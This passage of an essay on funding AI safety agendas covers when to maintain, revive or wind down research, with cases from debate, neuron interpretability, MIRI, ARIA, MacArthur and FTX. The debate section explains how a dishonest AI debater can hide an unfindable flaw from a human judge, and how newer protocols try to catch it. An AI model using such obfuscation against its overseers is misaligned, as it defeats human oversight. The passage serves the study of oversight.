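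The chance of revival also probably won't stay constant. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the agenda can be revived at all and, if it can, a 20% chance that this happens in any given year. The chance of revival in the first year is then 10%. Each year without a revival is evidence that the agenda can't be revived, so the estimate falls to 8.9% after one year, 7.8% after two, 6.8% after three and 5.8% after four. This funder should pay for four years and then stop, and can write the end date into the first grant.

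### How deadlines change the rule

As advanced AI gets closer, a dormant agenda's revival is less likely to come in time to matter, which lowers the value of maintaining it. But an agenda that can restart quickly also gains an advantage over one that somebody must rebuild.

To see both effects, suppose a revival is worth $10M if the work is ready before advanced AI arrives and nothing otherwise. A maintained agenda takes one year to become useful again, and a rebuilt one takes four. Ignoring the deadline, the chance of a revival is 10% a year, and the costs are as before.

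| Yearly chance that advanced AI arrives | Value of a year's upkeep if restart speed made no difference | Value counting restart speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.30M | $0.30M |
| 10% | $0.27M | $0.49M |
| 20% | $0.24M | $0.55M |
| 30% | $0.21M | $0.42M |
| 50% | $0.15M | $0.20M |
| 60% | $0.12M | $0.12M |

If advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the chance that a revival comes first is 8%. A maintained agenda would then have an 80% chance of being ready in time, so restarting it would be worth $8M minus the $1M cost, or $7M. A rebuilt agenda would take four years and have a 41% chance of being ready, so it would be worth $4.1M minus the $4M cost, or $0.1M. Multiplying the $6.9M difference by the 8% chance of a revival gives maintaining the agenda an expected benefit of $0.55M.

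A moderately close deadline, such as ten years, therefore makes the case for maintenance stronger than it would be with no deadline, but the case fails if the deadline is very close. With upkeep at $0.2M, the funder breaks even when advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving each year, which is an average wait of two years. Funders who share the shortest timelines common inside AI companies are near that point and should probably spend the money on work that is useful now.

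The result depends heavily on how much slower rebuilding is. If AI tools let a new team rebuild the agenda in one year for $1.5M, a year's upkeep would be worth at most $50,000.

### Debate and the argument nobody could refute

People who favour patience can point to the debate agenda, which ran into a serious theoretical obstacle in 2020 but received part of the large Resolution grant of 2026.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a game in which two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the more true and useful information. They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time who hears from only one AI can settle problems in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a proof short enough to check. With two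 perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's case, then the weakest step in the defence of that step, until what remains is simple enough to check.

In a first experiment, the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits but could see only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters competed to convince it. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. Irving and colleagues left open whether people would judge real arguments equally well.

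The PSPACE result assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two enormous secret primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to factor it. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can split the range where the smaller factor must lie in half and claim that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which one, at this split and at every later one.

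Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to defeat debate, because the honest proof looks so different from the dishonest one. The physics arguments worried them more. Honest arguments there were also long, and a dishonest opponent could insist that one contained a hidden flaw, so the two situations looked nearly the same to the judge. They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short or robust enough that checking random steps would expose it if it were false.

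### The repairs of 2023 to 2026

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras found a partial workaround in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their version, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the better expected result even with limited computing time. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form a human could judge, so the method loses much of its original appeal. For a large computer program, they would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

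*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restored the step-by-step version by changing the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

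If Alice doesn't know where her own argument fails, she can't show that any particular probability is wrong. In the factoring example, Bob could give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. Those probabilities are far too low to support Alice's conclusion, and she can't correct either one without finding the factor herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average with computing effort comparable to Alice's.

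But Bob can also defeat some true arguments by giving low probabilities to many steps at once. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. The method rejects correct arguments that nobody can put in a stable form, which is safe but limits how many questions debate can answer.

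The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of the separate probability of each subclaim. Three of the six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. A foundation that had funded a rescue in 2025 because of the theorem would have relied on a faulty proof, though it turned out to be repairable.

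Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler method for the same class of problems. In its example, an AI called Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that two thirds of the published papers in an area are correct and support it. The judge will accept the assumption if a majority do. If a majority don't, Alice must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites. Her opponent, Bob, then has a 25% chance of exposing a lie by checking one of her papers at random. Eleven such checks would catch her about 96% of the time, however many papers there are.

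If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses if he is right. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the first example. In a debate with d levels of subclaims, Bob's chance of reaching a lie is at least 1 in ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, there are nearly a million final subclaims, but at a sensitivity of 4 each attempt has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie.

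The method has two other advantages over its predecessor, prover-estimator debate. It guarantees honesty on each question rather than only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas Bob's winning strategy could previously depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect the new equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training.

They also proved that a method can't do substantially better than theirs on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, something it can question but knows nothing else about. All earlier theory of debate had treated human judgement this way. For a funder, the proof is one of the most useful results in the agenda's history, because it shows which kind of further theory is unlikely to extend debate to new problems.

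### How dormant was debate?

Debate is a poor example of a dormant agenda because people kept working on it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) followed the original proposal with a mathematical model and cites another early project that used debate to train an image classifier. Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed her about debate and imitative generalization, a technique that might add to it. In the undated talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman called human-moderated debate between AIs his group's main agenda in that direction.

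Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite three experiments with language models from 2023 and 2024 that found some signs of more accurate judgements on standard datasets. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported gains from also training the debaters. These results are encouraging but don't address the problem from 2020, because a method can improve a judge's average score and still fail against a debater who deliberately hides an error.

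One part of the agenda did stall. For about five years, nobody knew how to make step-by-step debate work against obfuscated arguments when both debaters had realistic computing power. A funder who looked only at that problem in 2023 could reasonably have called it stuck. The wider agenda was slow, in the sense used earlier, and the longest gap in the work described here is about two years.

Nobody seems to have funded debate specifically to keep it going. AI companies, universities and governments employed the people who continued the work. Irving, for example, stayed interested in it as he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, then to Britain's AI Security Institute, and finally to Resolution. Before his last move, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to use debate in arguing that a system is safe, including that its method avoids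 obfuscated arguments. Australia's industry department has since funded *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the country's AI safety institute.

Some of what revived the theory came from outside AI safety. The measure of sensitivity that Li and colleagues used comes from query complexity, a branch of computer science that studies how many questions an algorithm must ask. Theorists had developed it by 2016 for their own purposes. Li and colleagues also mention that developers now train models for mathematics with a debate-like method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. When others preserve part of an agenda at no cost to its funder, the funder should value maintenance only for what would otherwise be lost.

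Debate therefore supports patience with a slow agenda more than it supports paying for a dormant one. It also shows that a simple time limit could have ended useful work too early. A rule that stopped work on obfuscated arguments after three years without a solution would have stopped it in 2023, two years before prover-estimator debate appeared.

### The return of the neuron

Some interpretability researchers have recently returned to an even older idea, studying individual neurons. Many had set it aside because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

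In 2023, Bricken and colleagues, writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, trained sparse autoencoders on a small model with 512 neurons and extracted up to 131,072 features. They argued that several of these features had specific effects in the model and matched no single neuron. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons grow new responses from old ones. One neuron that began by detecting the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the final list of responses might think they were unrelated.

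The new evidence comes from several groups. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons described a model's workings as sparsely as autoencoders did. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a larger study by Goodfire, where Cammarata works. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in an open model with 35 billion parameters each time it processed text. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations.

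Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of what the neurons do. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. The passages that didn't were random text, which is easier to rule out than near misses. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

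Researchers at another company, Anthropic, reached similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron that did look odd promoted the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

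Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. The neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. This is a better practical record than autoencoders had in DeepMind's tests, mainly because neurons need no extra training. But as in those tests, simple trained classifiers still do better at detection.

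The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but asked which texts it had used. Safety researchers want to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, but descriptions that fit ordinary text might fail on jailbreaks, nonsense or patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The revival is promising for understanding models, but until someone tests the descriptions on such inputs, it is less certain that this work will help protect people from those models.

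This idea had not gone fully dormant either. Tigges and colleagues list researchers who kept studying neurons in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. More importantly, maintenance would have saved very little. Anyone can study the neurons in open models, the early papers are public, and recent AI agents can run experiments that once took a person weeks. If restarting costs about the same with or without upkeep, then under the rule funders should not pay for upkeep, however likely a revival is.

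A funder might still regret that so few people worked on neurons between 2023 and 2025. If Cammarata is right, a few more active sceptics could have saved the field years of effort on autoencoders. But that is a reason to fund a rival agenda while the favoured one is doing well, not to give maintenance funding to people who wait, since they would not have found the error.

### Reasons for doubt

Research on debate and neurons comes to mind because people returned to it. People rarely write about agendas that stayed dead, so the known revivals are a selected sample and give little evidence of how often revival happens. Suppose a foundation maintains 100 dormant agendas for up to ten years, each with a 1% yearly chance of revival. It can expect nine or ten revivals, which could make the program look successful. But with the costs used above, it would have spent about $191 million on upkeep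 to save about $29 million.

A fairer estimate would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. A funder could use a survey of alignment research from 2018 or 2019, mark the agendas that had gone quiet three years later, and count how many have since produced something that others use. The sample would be small and the judgements debatable, but a rough count would be better evidence than a few famous recoveries.

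Option value is too easy to claim. Almost any line of work might become useful someday, and since option value can't be negative, a funder can't rule an agenda out by arguing about the future alone. Supporters can make the claim testable by naming the event that would revive the agenda, its probability per year, and the cost of restarting with and without upkeep. In 2020, for example, supporters of debate could have named the discovery of a protocol that works despite obfuscated arguments. If supporters can say only that the future is uncertain, they have given the funder no reason to prefer their agenda to any other dormant one.

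Research is often harder to stop than to start, though some people defend maintenance by claiming the opposite. Once a programme pays salaries, its staff have a strong interest in its survival, and they usually know far more about the subject than whoever reviews it. A small grant may also never be reviewed, because a busy grantmaker can save more money by reviewing a large one.

The cost of stopping late can exceed the benefit of maintaining an agenda. The funder who started with a 10% chance of revival, and should have stopped after four quiet years, could expect to gain about $190,000 in total from those years. If the funder keeps paying for another five years, the expected losses more than cancel that gain. A foundation that doubts it will stop on time should therefore maintain only agendas that clear the rule by a wide margin. It can also pay for the four years' upkeep in advance, as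 a single sum with a published end date, so that funding ends unless someone makes a new case for it.

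## How an orderly wind-down works

A funder should end an agenda that is worth neither rescuing nor maintaining. The cheapest way is to let the last grant expire and say nothing. An orderly wind-down takes longer and costs more, so its benefits must justify the extra cost.

### The case for ending an agenda

For a rich funder, the money freed by a wind-down is often the smallest gain. In the earlier rescue example, moving $3M away from an agenda with a 34% chance of being viable gains only 0.03. If the chance were 10%, the move would gain 0.15.

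Freeing researchers usually matters more, but it helps other safety work only if some of them move to it instead of leaving the field, as a mathematician working on agent foundations might do by joining a bank.

Ending an agenda honestly also protects newcomers, who tend to assume that informed people believe in any agenda that is funded. Senior researchers may have picked up the funder's doubts, but students rarely hear them. Suppose a funder privately gives up on an agenda but renews it for three more years to avoid an awkward conversation, and four doctoral students choose the subject each year. Twelve people will have committed several years to work that its main funder has given up on.

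In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), Alexandra Toma, who has worked in philanthropy for more than 15 years, writes that some funders keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support". They are its only funder, but they give it too little money to do its work well. She blames ego, inertia and personal ties, among other things. Toma once closed an organisation herself and thinks more organisations should consider closing.

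Finally, ending one agenda properly makes the funder's other commitments more believable. Stopping criteria have little credibility if nobody has seen the funder apply them, but a funder that stops without warning gives its other grantees reason to doubt its promises. In an orderly wind-down, the funder applies its stopping criteria and still pays everything it promised.

### The steps and what they cost

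Suppose an agenda employs 12 people and costs $3M a year, including $2M for salaries, and its current grant has six months left.

The funder should begin by telling the staff privately, before they hear it from anyone else. Six months' notice costs nothing extra now, because the funder has already promised that money, but it costs $1.5M if the funder waits until the last week. Early notice also keeps staff who expect a renewal from hiring students or turning down other jobs, though those with the best alternatives may leave at once. The funder should say plainly that it will not renew and give the date, since vaguer warnings did not prepare the grantee in 80,000 Hours' account.

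The funder should give its reason when it announces the wind-down. It should say whether it thinks the agenda is refuted, too slow or overtaken, or whether it merely prefers to spend the money on something else. It should also say whether it is leaving one team, one method or a whole subject. Explaining this takes a few days' work and may start an argument, but the argument is useful if the funder has made a factual mistake and can still correct it.

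An exit grant gives people time to finish work or find other support. Six months' salary for everyone would cost $1M. The funder should pay it in full even to people who find a new job in the first month, because ending the grant when they find one would reward them for staying. The funder should also make clear that the grant is final, because a renewable exit grant would just be a smaller version of the old grant.

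Some projects should get extra time at the end to finish and write up their work, because results that exist only in notebooks and people's memories may otherwise be lost. The funder should choose these projects by weighing what each still needs against what it would yield. If four of the 12 people stay three extra months, their salaries cost about $170,000.

A funder can consider an agenda a poor use of its own money and still be glad for someone else to adopt it. A transfer requires a willing host, the right to take data and software along, and perhaps $100,000 for legal and moving costs. The quickest arrangement is often fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity handles the money and legal duties of a group that is not a legal entity. A transfer limits the damage if the funder has misjudged the agenda. But staff can put off looking for jobs in the vague hope of a transfer, so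 the search for a host needs a deadline.

The last step is to publish an account of what the researchers tried, what happened and why the funding ended. Writing it takes a few weeks of work, perhaps $30,000, and will probably embarrass someone, but it lets the next team with the same idea learn that others have tried it.

Together these steps cost about $1.3M, a little over five months of the agenda's normal budget. Deciding now and paying for all of them is therefore cheaper than putting off the decision for a year.

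### How MIRI ended two research programmes

MIRI, the research institute in Berkeley, ended two programmes that outsiders often confuse. Researchers in the older one, agent foundations, published much of their work. The second programme began in 2017 and was mostly secret. Its researchers hoped to find a way to build AI without gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. They wanted systems whose thinking would be easier to see and direct.

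At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 work but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, executive director Nate Soares wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong, so he could not tell whether the agenda was slow or refuted, in the terms used earlier. He did not need to know, because he thought advanced AI was coming too soon for work at that pace, and a slow agenda that misses the deadline is worth no more than a refuted one. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory and thought a rescue might be possible, but attempting one would have taken time away from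 the search for better plans.

Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and another funder had just awarded it $563,000. MIRI then decided not to hold a winter fundraiser and told donors it would make its case for funding once it had firmer plans. Some staff left, some moved to other research, and some kept trying to rescue the project.

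MIRI's leaders stated their reason well, calling their own main programme a failure and saying what they did not know about the cause before they asked anyone for more money. Their public account was much weaker because the work was secret. Outsiders had nothing to examine, and a new team with a similar idea still can't find out which of Soares's three explanations is right.

MIRI began moving towards communications and governance in 2023 and presented this as its new strategy in 2024. It now tries to persuade policymakers and the public that governments should suspend the development of frontier AI. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the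 team's focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship with its own restricted funding. They decided against both, and MIRI's only explanation in the newsletter was that parting ways made the most sense.

The newsletter said the researchers would continue their work independently. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that by 8 August he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding. The process that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting had taken up further time. He planned to carry on with agent foundations and had opened an account where readers could pay him directly.

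Demski knew for months that the team's future was in question, but he spent that time taking part in the decision instead of finishing research or arranging his next job. A funder can avoid this by keeping the deliberation short and starting the notice period only after it has decided.

Neither the newsletter nor Demski's post mentions an exit grant, but MIRI could have afforded one. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, partly because it had spent less than planned that year. At an illustrative salary of $150,000 a year, six months' pay for four researchers would have cost $300,000, less than 2% of those reserves.

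MIRI also left the transfer to others. In the comments under the newsletter, one reader asked why an organisation that wants to buy time for alignment research would not at least host some of it. A MIRI employee replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though the employee thought the world was better off with the team. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the team should be ready in case AI tools soon made such research much faster. After talking to the team's members, this commenter decided they would be better off in a home of their own, where they could raise money and set their own direction, than in an organisation with little hope for their work, and was already helping them find a fiscal sponsor. Resolution's new team now gives the agenda such a home, but it came two years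 later.

The newsletter itself praised the team's research, and one MIRI employee, speaking personally, later called the team an obvious success for its time, whose ideas had become basic to how AI safety researchers discuss agency. An employee is not a neutral judge, and influence on a discussion is weaker evidence than progress towards a safe system. But this praise is consistent with the decision, because MIRI's objection was about time.

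### A partial wind-down at ARIA

In a partial wind-down, a funder ends one part of an agenda and keeps the rest, sometimes expanding it. ARIA, the British research agency, did this in November 2025 with Safeguarded AI, its programme on mathematically guaranteed safe AI.

One technical part of the programme was a toolkit for writing models and safety specifications and checking proofs about them. Another was a set of specialised AI systems that could use the toolkit. ARIA was running a competition to choose a dedicated team to develop these systems, but cancelled it shortly before applications closed. Programme director David Dalrymple, known as davidad, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

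Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected by that point, and measurements by the evaluation organisation METR showed the same trend. He concluded that AI companies' general models would soon have many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop. That part of the agenda had been overtaken, in the sense used earlier.

ARIA kept the toolkit and broadened it. The original plan had concentrated on control systems for physical equipment, and the new one adds software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents whose actions people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. For a first demonstration, Dalrymple had in mind a firewall, mathematically proven to work, to protect power grids and water systems that now send their control signals over the internet. ARIA will also publish the toolkit openly so AI companies can train their models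 on it.

The two parts were easy to separate because the toolkit doesn't depend on who made the AI that uses it. A small trusted program checks each proof, so a user doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. If ARIA had kept the specialised AI and dropped the toolkit, the AI would have had nothing to work with. Other agendas may be harder to divide. A funder considering a partial wind-down can ask whether it would start the remaining part today as a separate project.

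Fast AI progress was a reason to stop at both ARIA and MIRI. MIRI's leaders thought their researchers would not solve the problem in time, so it remained unsolved when the team left. Dalrymple, by contrast, thought other people would soon do the work ARIA had planned to fund. His reasoning is more comfortable for a funder, but it depends on a forecast. If general models had improved more slowly, the toolkit would have had no capable user, and ARIA would have had to reopen the competition.

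Dalrymple's account also shows how a plan can continue by default. He had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant, yet it had not occurred to him that he could stop the process. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call. Cancelling so late wasted much of the applicants' effort, but waiting a few more weeks would have wasted all of it, along with the reviewers' time. A funder in this position could pay applicants something for their preparation, like an exit grant.

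### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

Ending a competition affects people who have not yet received any money. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation had supported nuclear security for more than three decades when it left the field. Its *Nuclear Challenges* reports that it had given $460 million over that time. Toma puts the foundation's recent giving at about $15 million a year, nearly a third of the roughly $47 million that private donors spent on nuclear issues.

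From 2015 the foundation concentrated on what it called a Big Bet, a time-limited programme to end the production of material that countries can use in nuclear weapons and to eliminate their stocks. It wanted a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. The evaluation, *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), counted 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. It found that grantees had produced many credible policy proposals, kept diplomatic channels open and contributed to particular decisions in the United States, Japan and Finland. But it found no evidence that the wider system was becoming stable enough for the long-term goals.

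The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to leave the nuclear field, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It announced the change in February 2021, made its last grant decisions in June 2022 and scheduled its last payments for the end of 2023. This gave grantees nearly three years between the announcement and the last payment. The foundation spent about $30 million in that period on a final programme, equal to two years of its usual giving in the field. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) breaks down most of that spending.

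| Purpose of the final grants | Amount | Grantees | Evaluators' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the field's main organisations going | $12.8M | 10 | Good progress |
| Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5M | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3M | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1M | 5 | Some progress |

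The exit grants, in the top row, worked best. They averaged almost $1.3 million, and recipients could spend them as they needed. Nearly half of recipients found at least some replacement money while the grants lasted. But most still worried about whether they could carry on as before, so even a generous exit grant often only delayed the funding problem.

The funding for new work was less successful. The evaluators noted that two years was too short to produce much rigorous research on deterrence. The grants for newcomers had a more serious problem. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. A foundation that is leaving a field should be wary of paying people to enter it, unless another funder has agreed to support them afterwards.

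The foundation handled its grantees with some care. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that interviewees were grateful for the staff's guidance and help in finding other money. The head of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which stood to lose $335,000 a year, wrote that the foundation told grantees in late spring 2021 that it was leaving the field. That was before the press reported it, but months after the February announcement. The foundation's staff later said that a funder should have a concrete plan for the end from the start and communicate clearly. Grantees who heard in February that a strategy was changing may not have realised that the money was ending.

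Other donors replaced part of the money. Toma expected Longview Philanthropy to give about $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of $5 million, though she also predicted a severe and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation, by then the largest private funder in the field, announced that a group of donors would give $10.2 million over two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). At about $5.1 million a year, this was close to the gap Toma had predicted, but it came 16 months after MacArthur's final payments were due, so an organisation with six months of reserves could have closed before then.

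### The FTX Future Fund stops overnight

The absence of these steps at the FTX Future Fund shows their value. The fund opened in late February 2022 and gave away money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in AI worth $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It approved many of them within 72 hours.

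On 10 November 2022, as FTX collapsed, the FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, in which they apologised and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Recipients had no notice, exit grants or time to finish their work. Funding stopped for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research, so good projects ended along with bad ones.

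Some grantees also had to give money back. When a company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can try to recover recent gifts for its creditors. The *FTX Examiner Report*, discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the total recovered without going to court at about $70 million, from more than 50 non-profits. Effective Ventures, a charity group, announced in its *EV updates* that it had paid the estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Paying grants in advance protects recipients if a donor loses interest or its shares fall, but it could not fully protect them from FTX's bankruptcy.

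Another funder, Open Philanthropy, supplied some of the missing steps. It invited applications from people who had never received their promised money and from those who wanted to set aside what they had received in case they had to return it. It spent $753,162 on career transitions for individuals who had lost Future Fund grants, and supported affected organisations separately. These were effectively exit grants, though Open Philanthropy had made none of the original promises.

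The collapse also hurt people who had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for work on the long-term future while it reconsidered its standards, although it honoured existing commitments and paid to prevent damaging disruption to its main grantees. The collapse affected nuclear security too, because Longview, a donor that Toma was counting on to replace MacArthur's money, relied partly on FTX. The Future Fund's grants had included $15 million for Longview to distribute in several areas, including nuclear weapons policy.

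### How other funders interpret an exit

Everyone knew why the Future Fund had stopped paying, so nobody needed to think less of the research. MacArthur's exit was harder to interpret. Ward Wilson, who campaigns against nuclear weapons, argued in *Why nuclear arms control is dead* (The Hill) that cautious arms control had failed, and treated the loss of MacArthur and seven other funders as evidence. Michael Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, attributed the same exit to fashion and fatigue. He thought MacArthur's nuclear grants had succeeded every year and that its new leaders simply felt they had to choose between causes.

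The main funder's reason for leaving matters because other funders can take an unexplained exit as evidence that the agenda isn't viable. Suppose a second funder gives an agenda a 50% chance of being viable, and thinks the main funder would leave a viable agenda 35% of the time and an unviable one 70% of the time. If the main funder leaves without explanation, the second funder should lower its estimate to 33%.

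Now suppose the main funder has a 30% chance of leaving because its priorities changed, whether or not the agenda is viable. The other exits happen because it lost confidence in the work, which has a 5% chance if the agenda is viable and a 40% chance if it is not. If the main funder truthfully says that its priorities changed, the second funder's estimate that the agenda is viable stays at 50%. If the main funder says that it lost confidence, the estimate falls to 11%. Giving the true reason therefore protects researchers whose work is still promising, but hurts those whose work is not.

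This works only if funders give the unflattering reason when it is true. Many will be tempted to blame changed priorities every time, out of kindness. Others would soon learn to ignore that explanation, and the estimate would drop to 33% whenever anyone gave it. If a foundation has written that its own favourite project largely failed, as MIRI did, it is easier to believe when it says that another project didn't fail.

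MacArthur said it ended its Big Bet because it saw no path to the program's goals in the time it had set, but that didn't explain why it was leaving the whole nuclear field. In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the Arms Control Association was puzzled that the foundation had not moved its money to other nuclear work with better prospects. Wilson and Krepon gave opposite explanations. They would have had less to guess if the foundation had added a sentence on why it was leaving the field.

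Observers can also count the same bad news several times. If three funders independently leave without explanation, the estimate in the example falls from 50% to 11%, but it should stop at 33% if two of them left only because the first did. Wilson's list included the Hewlett Foundation, but ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) explains that Hewlett had intended from the beginning for its programme to be temporary, though it had not set an end date. Its departure was therefore weak evidence that arms control had failed, which a published end date would have made obvious.

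However well a funder explains its exit, the agenda still loses the money. Under the earlier threshold formula, an agenda with $2M a year from one funder and $1M from another produces 0.5. If the larger funder leaves, the remaining $1M produces only 0.1, and the smaller funder may reasonably leave too, even if it admires the research. This danger is greater in AI safety than it was in nuclear security, because Coefficient supplies a larger share of the money than MacArthur did. If Coefficient leaves for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, it should tell other funders privately before announcing its exit and reduce its funding over a year or two, so that they have time to replace it.

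## What happens to the researchers

If nobody replaces the lost money, the agenda's researchers have to move to other work, which is called redeployment. How well redeployment goes depends largely on how much of their skill is general, meaning useful in many agendas rather than only one.

Some of a researcher's skills are useful outside their agenda, while others are mostly specific to it. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's agent foundations team, mentors fellows at MATS, a programme that trains people in AI safety research. MATS's *Abram Demski* lists the ability to read and write proofs and some fluency in probability and expected utility theory as essential. A mathematician could use all of these in a bank or an AI company. Familiarity with updateless decision theory and logical induction, which few people outside agent foundations use, is only preferred. In work on sparse autoencoders,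 training networks and running controlled experiments are general skills, while knowing how to tune an autoencoder is mostly specific to the agenda.

### What a wind-down frees and destroys

Skills specific to an agenda are worth no more than the agenda itself. If the agenda is refuted, little is lost when researchers stop using them, but if it is only slow, winding it down wastes expertise that took years to build. General skills stay useful either way, but employers outside AI safety also pay well for them, so the researchers who could most easily move to another agenda are often the most likely to leave the field.

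Suppose a year of a researcher's work is worth 1 if it goes to a good agenda, and the old agenda has a 34% chance of being viable, as in the earlier example. Keeping the researcher there is worth 0.34 a year. Assume that after a wind-down the researcher has a 60% chance of staying in AI safety, and that 70% of their skill carries over. The move is then worth 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, in the first year, so winding down is already the better choice in that year.

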